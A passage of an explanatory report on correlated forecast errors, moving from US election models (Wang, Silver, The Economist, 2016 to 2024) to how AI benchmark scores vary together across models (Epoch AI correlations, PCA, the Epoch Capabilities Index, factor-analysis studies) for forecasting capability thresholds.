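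Before the 2020 election, Wang set a minimum of two points for the shared error. Wang wrote on the Princeton Election Consortium site that this would have given Clinton a 68% chance of winning in 2016. That figure looks too low, because the post gives her final Meta-Margin as 1.1 points, while the final projection listed a margin of 2.2 and an error of 1.1. With a two-point error, the t distribution gives her about 69% at a margin of 1.1 and 82% at 2.2.

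Silver's more complex model simulated errors shared across the whole country, within regions, and within groups of voters such as white evangelicals. It based the size of these errors on how accurate polls had been since 1972. Silver said the correlation of polling errors was the most important reason the model gave Trump higher odds. The forecast was also wider because about 12% of the electorate was undecided or supported a third party, compared with 3% in 2012.

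Regional errors mattered in the 2016 presidential election. National polls missed by about two points, no worse than usual. Clinton beat her polls in 11 states and the District of Columbia, most of which she would have won anyway. She fell short of her polls by 4 points in Michigan, 5 in Pennsylvania and 6 in Wisconsin, and lost all three. Under a model with one national shock and independent state errors, that cluster of Midwestern misses would have looked like a coincidence.

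More polls would not have helped much. Votamatic (2016), another forecasting site, had a database of 1,371 state polls and still predicted 323 electoral votes for Clinton. Silver's forecast is open to criticism too. A writer in Nautilus objected that small changes in the assumed correlated error change the probability so much that publishing a single figure is misleading. The table above supports this objection, which is a good reason to publish the table instead of a single figure.

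Even forecasters who model correlated errors can forget to do so for some of their data. On election night the statistician Andrew Gelman and a colleague, Kremp, updated a forecast as early-voting tallies came in. Their model included correlated errors across states, though Gelman suspected the correlations were too low. But it treated the errors in the early-vote estimates as independent, so each tally that favoured Clinton counted as new evidence, and the forecast wrongly raised her chance of winning to almost 100%. In *Election forecasting updating error*, Gelman called the result "illusory precision".

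### The Economist's 2020 model

Gelman then helped build a model for *The Economist* that made the correlations explicit. *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, 2020) describes how it works, and the journal version, *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the US Presidential Election* (2020), has the full equations.

The model keeps an estimate of opinion in every state on every day, on the logit scale. Opinion moves as a random walk, so each day's values are the previous day's plus a random step:

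μₜ ~ MVN(μₜ₋₁, Σ)

μₜ is the list of all state values on day t. MVN stands for the multivariate normal distribution, a set of bell curves with correlations between them. The covariance matrix Σ says how large the daily steps are and how closely each pair of states moves together. If Ohio has new polls and Iowa has none, the estimate for Iowa moves too.

A poll measures opinion imperfectly. For poll i, in state s on day t, the expected share is:

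θᵢ = logit⁻¹(μₛ,ₜ + αᵢ + ζᵢ + ξₛ)

αᵢ collects known habits of the poll, such as the pollster's usual lean, whether it reached people by phone or online, and whether it adjusted for party. ζᵢ is extra error belonging to that poll alone. ξₛ is an error that every poll in the state has in common, and these errors are correlated across states:

ξ ~ MVN(0, Σ_ξ)

No amount of polling in Wisconsin can separate μ from ξ, because every Wisconsin poll contains both. National polls help only a little, because the model treats their error as a weighted average of the same state errors. The uncertainty in ξ therefore remains until election day, whereas Wang's model had no such lasting uncertainty. The starting estimate for election day comes from a separate forecast based on the economy, presidential approval and past results, and is then revised using the polls.

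To get the correlations in Σ, the team calculated how states had correlated in past election results and in other traits, such as education. They set every negative correlation to zero, then added a constant to every entry in the matrix, which raised all the correlations. They used the same matrix, rescaled, for the polling errors.

Adding a constant c to every entry of the matrix is equivalent to adding a national shock with variance c that affects all states equally. After the matrix is rescaled to correlations, a correlation of r becomes (r + c) / (1 + c). If c were 1, the correlation between two states with nothing in common would rise from 0 to 0.5, and the correlation between two similar states would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. The method therefore combines the one-factor model with a measure of how similar each pair of states is.

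Heidemanns and colleagues acknowledge that much of this was judgement. They chose which traits to include and how far opinion could plausibly move in a day, and they set the details of the matrix to get reasonable national and state swings. They started from a polling error of 3%, based on historical data, and looked at whether the output made sense. Cross-validation on the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections was a partial check, but three elections contain only three national shocks. They also assumed that the same matrix could describe both changes in opinion and polling errors. States whose voters change their minds together may well have polls that err together, since both depend on who lives there, but this isn't guaranteed.

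### Asking what follows from one unlikely event

FiveThirtyEight kept its code secret, so outsiders spent the summer and autumn of 2020 guessing at the correlations between states in its model. One of its published maps showed Joe Biden winning every state except New Jersey, a safe Democratic state. In late October, a reader of Gelman's blog found a file on the FiveThirtyEight site with all 40,000 simulated elections, and Gelman analyzed it in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*.

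The method needs no access to the model. Pick an event the forecast treats as unlikely, keep only the simulations in which it happens, and count how often other events happen in them. Then compare with the remaining simulations and ask whether the change makes sense. Gelman began with a Trump win in New Jersey:

| If Trump… | …his chance in another state is | If he doesn't, it is |
|---|---|---|
| wins New Jersey | Alaska 58% | 80% |
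| wins New Jersey | Pennsylvania 39% | 13% |
| wins Wisconsin | Pennsylvania 61% | 6% |
| wins Washington | Mississippi 31% | 90% |

The Wisconsin row is sensible. The Alaska row is very odd, because winning New Jersey should make a Republican more likely to win Alaska, not less. Trump won New Jersey in about 1% of the simulation runs, or about 400, which is too many for chance to explain the 22-point gap. The two states' vote shares in the last row had a correlation of −0.42.

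Gelman had expected to find that FiveThirtyEight was adding wide, independent errors to each state, which would usually make a Trump win in New Jersey a local fluke. The Pennsylvania row fits that. The two states' simulated votes had a correlation of 0.43, so a ten-point surprise in New Jersey should have moved Pennsylvania by about 4.3 points on average, enough to put Trump over 50% there. But he won Pennsylvania in only 39% of the simulations in which he won New Jersey, so the two states' votes were less closely linked in extreme simulations than in ordinary ones.

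But many of the ordinary correlations were also low or negative, and Gelman saw how this could have widened the state forecasts. Suppose there are fifty equal states and the national average should have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the correlation between every pair of states is 0.8, each state needs a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If it is 0.4, more of the state errors cancel, so each state needs 3.1 points. The national forecast has the same spread in both cases, but the lower correlation makes upsets in safe states much more likely. FiveThirtyEight, for example, gave Biden a 2–3% chance of winning Alabama.

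Gelman guessed that the negative correlation arose because the team had calculated correlations from a set of state characteristics without asking how they related to the forecast. Mississippi and Washington differ in almost everything, so they look like opposites on such a measure, but that is little guide to how their forecast errors are related. Polls could be off everywhere or opinion could swing late, and either would tend to push both states in the same direction. A forecaster makes the same mistake with benchmarks by assuming that forecast errors are correlated in the same way as the scores themselves.

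Silver replied that the correlations came from microdata (records of individual voters), that the *Economist* team kept making wrong assumptions about the model, and that the team's complaints were "more debatable than wrong". His reply has some merit. Some of Gelman's readers argued that a huge upset in one state is more likely to have a local cause, because national swings are limited in size. Polls in 2016 did err in opposite directions, underestimating Clinton in Washington and California and overestimating her in the Midwest, and Gelman conceded the general point.

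Adam Pearce compared both models' simulations on the site cur.at (2020) and found that 242 pairs of states, about a fifth of the total, had negative correlations in FiveThirtyEight's model. Pearce suggested that the model was allowing for a broad political realignment, and added that this would make sense for a forecast of 2024 but not for an election a week away, with sixty million ballots already cast.

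Gelman's argument is stronger, at least on Alaska. The polling errors of two very different states could plausibly have a modest negative correlation. But if Trump won New Jersey, the polling error would be far larger, and the most likely explanation would be something that happened across the country. A single correlation can't describe both situations, so the tails of a joint forecast need to be checked separately.

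### The Economist's own tails

The *Economist* team examined its own model in the same way. In October the model gave Biden a 95% chance of winning the presidency and a more than 99% chance of winning the popular vote. *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, a post on Gelman's blog, attributes the second figure to the model's use of normally distributed errors. A tied popular vote was about three standard deviations from the forecast. The chance of a miss at least that large in Trump's favour is about 0.13% under a normal distribution and about 2% under a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom.

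The team had compared the two distributions months earlier, when Biden's estimated chance of winning was about 85%, found little difference and kept the simpler one. As election day approached and the polls held steady, the outcomes in which Biden lost moved into the tail, where the choice of distribution matters. According to the post, the team could have foreseen this by simulating a few more months of steady polls.

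It also reports a test of whether the model was using state polls at all. The team had doubts because the forecast intervals were similar in width from state to state, however many polls a state had. They moved every Pennsylvania poll 4 points toward Biden and ran the model again, and its estimate for Pennsylvania rose by about 3 points. The estimate moved less than the polls because the model allows for possible bias common to all Pennsylvania polls. The size of this adjustment seemed about right to the team.

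*Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* reports a backtest of the model on 150 state results from the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections. Nearly 10% of the results fell outside the 95% intervals, and a couple were three or four standard deviations from the forecast. Three were so extreme that one such result should occur only once in about 6,000 forecasts. Using Student-t errors improved the coverage slightly.

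In the comments, a reader found that the code had exported 90% intervals instead of 95% ones for those elections. Elliott Morris, the *Economist* journalist on the team, fixed the bug but thought the plots were still correct. If they weren't, having 10% of results outside the intervals would be expected, but the very extreme misses would remain. Nobody had noticed the extreme misses earlier because the team had been checking swing states and national totals, and the worst misses were in places like Hawaii and Wyoming.

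Biden won with 306 electoral votes. Fortune (2020) calculated that the errors in battleground states were about as large as in 2016. FiveThirtyEight had expected Biden to win Wisconsin by 8.3 points and Pennsylvania by 4.7, but he won them by 0.6 and 1.2. Both forecasters picked the right winner despite another large error in one direction, but they would have picked the wrong one if Biden's lead in the polls had been as small as Clinton's.

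### Seven swing states in 2024

By 2024 Silver had left FiveThirtyEight and was running a model independently. Seven states were close enough to decide the contest between Trump and Kamala Harris, and they could split between the two candidates in 128 ways. In *The 128 paths to the White House*, Silver reported a run of 70,000 simulations from late September. If each state were an independent coin toss, each combination would come up about 547 times, or in 0.8% of simulations. The most common combination came up 15,273 times, or 22%, and the rarest came up twice.

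In the model, polls could miss across the board or, more likely, in regional clusters, with errors in Michigan and Wisconsin moving together, as did those in Georgia and North Carolina. Silver described five broad ways the polls could turn out, including an error that favoured one candidate in the industrial Midwest and the other in the South.

The election-day forecast was nearly even. Harris won slightly more than half of 80,000 simulations, and the polling averages had the candidates within 1.2 points of each other in six of the seven states (Salon, *Nate Silver's final forecast*, 2024). Yet the seven states were far from certain to split. The model gave Trump a 20% chance of winning all seven and Harris a 14% chance, as Silver reported after the vote (*The model exactly predicted the most likely election map*, 2024).

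We can use the one-factor model to estimate the correlation this implies. With seven even-odds states and ρ = 0.5, the shared shock Z and each state's own shock have equal weight, so Trump sweeps if every state shock is greater than −Z. Since −Z and the seven state shocks are eight independent draws from the same bell curve, the chance that −Z is the lowest is 1 in 8, or 12.5%. At ρ = 0.6, the chance of a sweep is about 16%. Silver's two sweep probabilities average 17%, which implies a correlation of a little over 0.6 between the errors in these states in his model. This estimate is rough because the seven states weren't all exactly even and some pairs were more strongly correlated than others.

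Trump won all seven swing states, and the presidency by 312 electoral votes to 226. Prospect put the average error in those states at 1.3 points per candidate, and cited an ABC News analysis that found these were the smallest swing-state errors of the century. When races are this close, a small error in the same direction in every state is enough to allow a sweep.

Leaving out the correlations makes a narrow favourite look safe, because it means treating state errors as independent, and independent errors cancel out. The model of Chernov, Elenev and Song, used in the previous section's Arizona and Georgia example, gave Trump a 72.6% chance of winning in 2024. Without the correlations between states, it would have given him almost 90%, as UCLA Anderson Review reports. They estimated the correlations from how polls and betting prices had moved together during the campaign, and found that two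 factors explained the vast majority of that movement. *The Economist* had instead used past results and state traits to estimate its correlations.

### How much one election can prove

The exact map that occurred, counting every state, was the most common in Silver's simulations, but it came up in only 6% of them. A forecaster who assumed somewhat different correlations between states could easily have found the same map most common, so the match supports his model less than his triumphant title suggests.

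A Trump sweep had a 0.8% chance if the seven states were independent coin tosses. Silver's model gave it 20%, about 25 times as much, so the result is strong evidence against independence. It is almost no evidence about how strong the correlation was. A Trump sweep has a 12.5% chance with ρ at 0.5 and a 16% chance with ρ at 0.6, and these are too close to tell apart from one sweep. Trump's 2016 victory is likewise strong evidence against a 1% forecast when the alternative is 29%, but it hardly helps in choosing between 29% and the 15% that another model gave.

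More elections would help show whether a forecaster is overconfident, but slowly. If a forecaster always gives the favourite a 90% chance when the true chance is 80%, we should expect about two upsets in ten presidential elections, which take forty years, instead of one. But even if 90% were correct, two or more upsets would happen 26% of the time. The forecaster will also have rebuilt the model several times over those forty years, so the results won't test any single model.

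For some purposes, a forecaster can count the fifty states separately. The *Economist* team noted that its extreme misses in the backtest went in both directions and fell in different years, so it couldn't blame them on having only three elections. State results are good evidence about errors particular to a state but poor evidence about the shared error, because each election supplies only one new draw of it. With a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, the average error of fifty states has as much variance as the average of 1.6 independent ones.

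Because calibration is so hard to check, incentives may shape the uncertainty that forecasters report, as Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*. Forecasters have a reason to stay near 50%, since they rarely look foolish there. Wang had accused FiveThirtyEight of something similar before the 2016 vote, describing its model as biased away from whoever was ahead. The best protection available is to publish the simulations, as both teams did in 2020, so that others can spot an implausible joint forecast before the election instead of waiting for several more elections.

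### What carries over to benchmarks

Much of this applies to AI forecasting. The size of the shared error deserves more effort than any other number in the forecast. It has to be estimated from past forecast errors, because it can't be inferred from how scores move or how closely fields resemble each other. The forecast also needs to model correlated errors within each source of evidence, including late evidence that seems to confirm the rest. The New Jersey and Alaska test works on any set of simulations, and a later section applies it to an AI forecast.

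These differences mostly make AI capabilities harder to forecast than elections. An election has a fixed date, and Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polling error hardly changes in the final month, so forecasters can learn from past elections how accurate the last polls tend to be. AI developers choose when to release their models, so forecasters of benchmark scores have to model the timing of releases as well as the size of the errors.

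Election forecasters also have few past elections to learn from. FiveThirtyEight could draw on eleven presidential elections before 2016, plus hundreds of state races, and serious analysts' estimates of the shared error still differed by a factor of five. Few AI benchmarks stay useful for more than a few years, and scored forecasts exist for only some of them. Anyone who puts a single value on ρ for cyber, biology and AI research is claiming to know more than election forecasters did with a much longer record. Giving a range is more honest, and planners can check what happens at both ends.

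Polls also estimate the same vote shares that officials later count, and nearly everyone accepts the count after a few weeks. A benchmark score is only indirect evidence of whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and the company that built the model usually makes that judgement. A capability forecast can be wrong about the score, the link between score and threshold, or the company's judgement, and each of these errors may be shared across several fields.

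Finally, the states vote on the same day, so a forecaster can learn about Michigan from a surprise in Wisconsin, but the surprise doesn't change how Michigan votes. Election models therefore have no term for one outcome affecting another. Someone who copies their covariance matrix to forecast AI capabilities will have to add one, because crossing one capability threshold can speed up or delay crossing another.

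## How benchmark scores vary together across AI models

AI forecasters have few scored forecasts to learn from, but they have benchmark scores for hundreds of models. Models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on others, and forecasters can measure this much as *The Economist*'s team measured how similar the states were. It is much less clear how far this helps a planner predict whether next year's surprises in cybersecurity, biology and AI research will happen together.

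### Rank correlations between benchmarks

The median rank correlation of 0.73 quoted earlier comes from a table that Epoch AI publishes for pairs of benchmarks. The table uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two benchmarks instead of their scores. For n models without ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a cyber benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a biology benchmark. The two ranks differ by one place for four of the models and match for the other, so Σd² is 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

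Epoch AI chose ranks because the S-curves described in the first section distort the gaps between percentage scores but not the order of the models.

Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. (Epoch AI's web page swaps these medians in one paragraph and gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15. Its newsletter confirms the medians given here, for 15 benchmarks.) A model's rank on one maths test therefore predicts its rank on another maths test only slightly better than it predicts its rank on a coding test.

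To limit noise, Epoch AI kept only benchmarks for which every pair had at least five models in common. But with only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would still have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median across about a hundred pairs is less noisy than any single pair's correlation, though many of those pairs reuse the same models. The planner also can't look up the pairs that matter most, because Epoch AI has no category for cybersecurity or biology.

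### Principal components and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a large table of correlations in a few numbers. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance across models. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If every pair of p standardised benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component is the plain sum of the scores. Its share of the variance is r + (1 − r)/p, the same formula that gave the variance of an average of forecast errors.

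Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first component explains about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so a model gets a high value on it by doing well on nearly every benchmark. The largest weights range from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

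If every pair of the 15 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73, the first component would have explained about 75% of the variance, not half. The two analyses covered different benchmarks and processed the scores differently, so a forecaster shouldn't treat either figure as the true strength of general capability.

Epoch AI compared the other components with components from random data of the same shape to see which were more than noise. The second was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise would produce. Models rank high on the second component if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company, and relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

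PCA needs a complete table, but most models have scores on only some benchmarks. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, took each model's best result across reasoning settings, and converted the scores to logits. For each missing score, it found the five most similar models with a score on that benchmark and averaged their scores, giving more similar models more weight. Scores filled in this way repeat patterns already in the data, so they probably make the components look clearer than they would with a complete table. The method will also make a model look ordinary if it is unusual mainly on benchmarks where it has no score.

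### One deep ability, or many bought separately

The same post offers two possible explanations for why a single component accounts for so much of the variance. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. Because customers want models that can do many things, developers pay for work on all of them at once, and scores rise together.

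Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, and AI history has examples of each. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next piece of text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. According to the post, Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests the contingent world, although such training could still turn out to generalise well.

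A better test would be to see whether scores still follow the general component on a benchmark of an unusual task that no model had trained on. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for them.

The joint forecasts should differ between the two worlds. In the deep world, a better training method improves cyber, biology and AI research skills together, including skills that nobody trained for or thought to test. The one-factor model with a high ρ would describe this well.

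In the contingent world, the fields mainly share a budget. Scores rise together while developers can afford to work on every field, and a slump in investment would slow all of them. But if money or staff became scarce, a developer might move specialists from biology to cyber, and the forecast errors for the two fields would then tend to have opposite signs. A developer could also hold down a model's skill in virology by not paying for the relevant training data. An estimate of ρ from years of plentiful investment would therefore be wrong for a year in which developers had to choose between fields.

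### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI's single number for each model suits the deep world better. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the logit formula from the first section, rearranged to give a score. Capability is the model's ECI. Difficulty is the ECI at which a model should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

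WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its expected score on WeirdML is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.08 × 4.6)), or 59%. The same calculation gives 72% on ARC-AGI. Because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

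A forecaster can use these slopes as loadings. If general capability comes in five points above forecast, the logit will be 0.4 higher than forecast on WeirdML and 1.05 higher on ARC-AGI. As long as the single-number assumption holds, an error in the capability forecast shifts every benchmark in the index by an amount set by that benchmark's slope.

That assumption fits the data fairly well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted an earlier version of the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The fitted formula explained 71% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. They also compared its capability estimates with a measure from outside the index, the "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.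 Estimated capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark.

The formula's prediction errors fit the Claudiness pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. A forecaster who used only the ECI would treat these differences as noise, although they probably reflect what each company chose to work on.

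A bigger gap for planners is that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. Ho and colleagues suspect their choice of benchmarks leaned towards maths and reasoning. An index built from such tests may predict performance on cyberattacks or laboratory work, but its good fit to other benchmarks doesn't show that it does.

### Six structures compared

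*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested the single-factor assumption against five alternatives. It used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. The leaderboard has six benchmarks: IFEval (following precise instructions), BBH (multi-step reasoning), MATH Level 5 (mathematical problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (loosely structured reasoning about stories) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge across many subjects).

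The team used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies in advance which questions depend on which hidden factors, estimates the loadings, and then checks how closely the result reproduces the correlations between questions. PCA instead finds whichever weighted sums capture the most variance. Because there were far too many questions to analyse at once, the team repeated the analysis on 400 random samples of them.

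| Structure | Misfit to correlations (RMSEA) | Accuracy on held-out answers (AUC) | Average error on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| A general factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| One factor per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
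| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

RMSEA measures how far the correlations implied by a structure are from the observed ones, so lower is better, and researchers traditionally call anything up to 0.06 a close fit. AUC is the chance that the fitted structure assigns a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

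The team preferred the fifth structure, known as the bifactor model. It had the lowest prediction error, tied for the best accuracy and fitted the correlations almost as well as any other. It explains each answer with two independent abilities:

performance on a question = a × general ability + b × ability specific to that benchmark + noise

This has the same form as the one-factor model for forecast errors.

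The structure with unrelated factors predicted individual answers as accurately as the bifactor model, because an AI model's other MATH answers are enough to predict its next one. But it implies that skill at MATH is unrelated to skill at GPQA, and it fit the correlations worst, a problem that testing benchmarks one at a time can miss.

The most flexible structure fitted the correlations best but predicted new answers poorly, which suggests that it had fitted chance patterns in the sample. When the team shuffled the questions at random among the six benchmarks, flexible structures still fitted well. A good fit alone is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark factors correspond to real skills.

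The bifactor result may exaggerate the general factor. Bifactor models are known to do this in data on people, but nobody has established whether they do it for language models. On the other hand, all six structures underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related.

Hardy and colleagues then examined how each factor varied with model size and tuning. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 1.05 units on the general factor and 0.52 on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, but with changes of 0.13 or less in either direction on the other five. Tuning a model to follow instructions in a chat format was associated with a rise of 1.82 on the factor specific to IFEval and a fall of 1.03 on the one specific to MuSR, although the second estimate was much less stable. These results are correlational, but they suggest that an unexpectedly large model would beat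 forecasts on most benchmarks, while an unexpected change in tuning could raise some scores and lower others.

### How many factors there are

Researchers have reported between one and eight factors underlying benchmark scores. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reviews three of the earlier studies. Ilić (2023) extracted a single general factor from two collections of benchmarks and found that larger models scored higher on it. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three related factors in HELM, another collection, and scores on each also rose with model size. Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced the scores to a few principal components and estimated how each family of models improved on them as it scaled up.

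*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest count. It tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgement. Its tasks were more varied than those in most other studies, and its rule for keeping factors was more generous. It kept enough factors to account for 85% of the variance, whereas Epoch AI kept only components that stood out from random data. The number of factors therefore depends partly on the tasks and the rule, so a forecaster can't simply look up how many shared shocks to model.

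Cai and colleagues settled on four skills, after a statistical test showed little gain from adding more. They had 285 models from 170 families, where a family is a group of models that share a design and training recipe. In their framework, each skill of a model has two parts:

skill = the family's own level + the effect of the model's size and amount of training data

Across model families, the estimated correlation between a family's own levels on two skills was above 0.5 for the skills measured by BBH and MATH, by BBH and HellaSwag (a test of common sense), and by HellaSwag and IFEval.

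These correlations are closer to what the planner needs than Epoch AI's 0.73, because they exclude the part of performance that size and training data explain. Suppose a forecaster knows how large the next model will be and how much data it will train on, but not how good its training recipe is. The forecast error is then roughly how far the model's family scores above or below what size and data predict. A recipe that is good for one skill tends to be good for others, so errors on different skills tend to go in the same direction. The comparison isn't exact, because the families date from different times and a real forecaster would know something about recent recipes.

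The framework also shows that having more or less compute than expected can affect benchmarks differently, depending on how the developer divides it between model size and training data. Model size had an estimated effect of 0.84 on common sense and 0.43 on maths, while the amount of training data had an estimated effect of 0.38 on common sense and 0.77 on maths. A forecaster who uses one shared shock for "more compute than expected" would miss this difference.

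### The same two benchmarks at −0.64 and +0.5

The correlation between two benchmarks depends heavily on which models are in the sample. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) provides the clearest example, using the same leaderboard as Hardy and colleagues. The rank correlation between MATH and MuSR was about +0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a subset of 188 models that had detailed public scores.

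Size explains part of the reversal, because the full leaderboard ranges from tiny to very large models, and larger models tend to do better on both tests. But when Sha and Zhao adjusted for size, the correlation in the full leaderboard fell only to +0.32, and the correlation in the subset hardly changed, at −0.63. Something else must also separate the two groups, and Sha and Zhao suggest selection or differences in training style.

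The 188 models included a disproportionate number of well-known ones, and this kind of selection can make two skills look negatively correlated even if they are unrelated among models in general. Suppose a model becomes well known only if it is unusually good at maths or at soft reasoning. Models that are poor at both would then be missing from the sample, so any model in it that is weak at maths must be strong at soft reasoning.

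Frontier models are also a selected group. Sha and Zhao calculated an "effective dimensionality" for the six benchmarks, which is roughly the number of independent things they measure:

effective dimensionality = 1 / (sum of the squared variance shares of all components)

The result is 1 if one component holds all the variance and 2 if two components hold half each. It was 1.7 for the whole leaderboard. Across groups of 500 models ordered by average score, it fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The strongest models had more varied score profiles than those just below them, possibly because their developers had different priorities.

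The frontier score on each benchmark depends only on the best model, which can differ from one benchmark to the next. The model with the highest average on the leaderboard ranked 441st on MATH. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by their general factor instead of the published average, only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. An analyst can therefore know much more about how scores correlate across thousands of models than about how the few leading ones differ. The leaderboard also contains only open models, so even its strongest entries may be a poor guide to the models that concern the planner.

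The subjects of two tests don't reliably predict how closely their scores correlate. MMLU-Pro has questions in 14 subjects, including biology and computer science, and the average correlation between subjects was 0.95. Models rank almost identically in all of them, probably because every subject uses the same kind of exam question. BigCodeBench covers only practical coding, yet Sha and Zhao found about eight statistically significant dimensions in it, because its tasks make very different logical demands. Scores on a biology exam and a cybersecurity exam may therefore correlate closely just because both are exams. It would be risky to assume that the ability to plan a laboratory procedure correlates as closely with the ability to break into a network.

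### Other distortions

Scores on two benchmarks can be strongly correlated across models from different years even if they are unrelated among models of the same age. Suppose scores on each benchmark rise by one logit a year, and scores among models of the same age are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of one logit on each benchmark. A sample with equal numbers of models from six successive years would still give a correlation of 0.74. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 is unlikely to come entirely from the passage of time, but it doesn't show how closely scores are related among models of the same age. Some benchmarks provide better evidence of this because they cover a shorter period. Fiction.liveBench, for example, includes only models released since December 2024, and Epoch AI expects model rankings to be less consistent across benchmarks over such a short period.

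Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies of a few base models. If one base model is good at maths and bad at following instructions, three hundred copies of it will look like three hundred independent pieces of evidence for a trade-off between the two skills. Hardy and colleagues warn that such copies make estimates look more precise than they are and bias them towards the most copied model families. In their analysis of size and tuning, they grouped models by contributor to allow for this.

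Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which left about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible combinations empty. The gaps aren't random, because developers choose which results to publish and may leave out the embarrassing ones. Epoch AI counters this by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards that publish results whether or not they are flattering. It also requires at least four scores per model. These steps make the index fairer, but they can't recover the scores of models that nobody tested.

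When every model scores near 0% or 100% on a benchmark, their ranking is mostly luck, which pulls the benchmark's correlation with others towards zero. Ceiling effects can also look like a change in what a benchmark measures. On SWE-bench Verified, the effective dimensionality fell by 28% as AI agents went from solving 25% of the tasks to 66%. When Sha and Zhao repeated the calculation on 70 tasks whose variance had barely changed, the decline disappeared.

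Floor effects, where most models score close to zero on a benchmark, are more worrying for someone watching danger thresholds. Ho and colleagues think these low scores cause their method to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often new and hard, so a forecaster who trusted the estimated difficulty would expect high scores on them later than they arrive.

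### From a cross-section to a forecast error

Despite these problems, a comparison across models gives the forecaster a starting structure. It suggests a strong general factor, perhaps a second that separates agentic tasks from vision and maths, and a separate part for each benchmark. It also supplies rough loadings. With WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for instance, a forecaster can write each error on the logit scale as:

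error = slope × error in general capability + the benchmark's own error

The slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, as before. Suppose each benchmark's own error has a standard deviation of 0.4 and is independent of everything else. The correlation between the two forecast errors then depends on how far off the forecast of general capability usually is:

| Typical error in forecast capability, in ECI points | Correlation between the two benchmarks' errors |
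|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.82 |

The loadings are the same in every row. Forecast errors on the two benchmarks will be mostly separate unless the forecaster predicts general capability badly, in which case both forecasts will miss together. We can't tell which row applies from the spread of capability among existing models, because much of it comes from known differences in age, size and budget that a competent forecast already includes.

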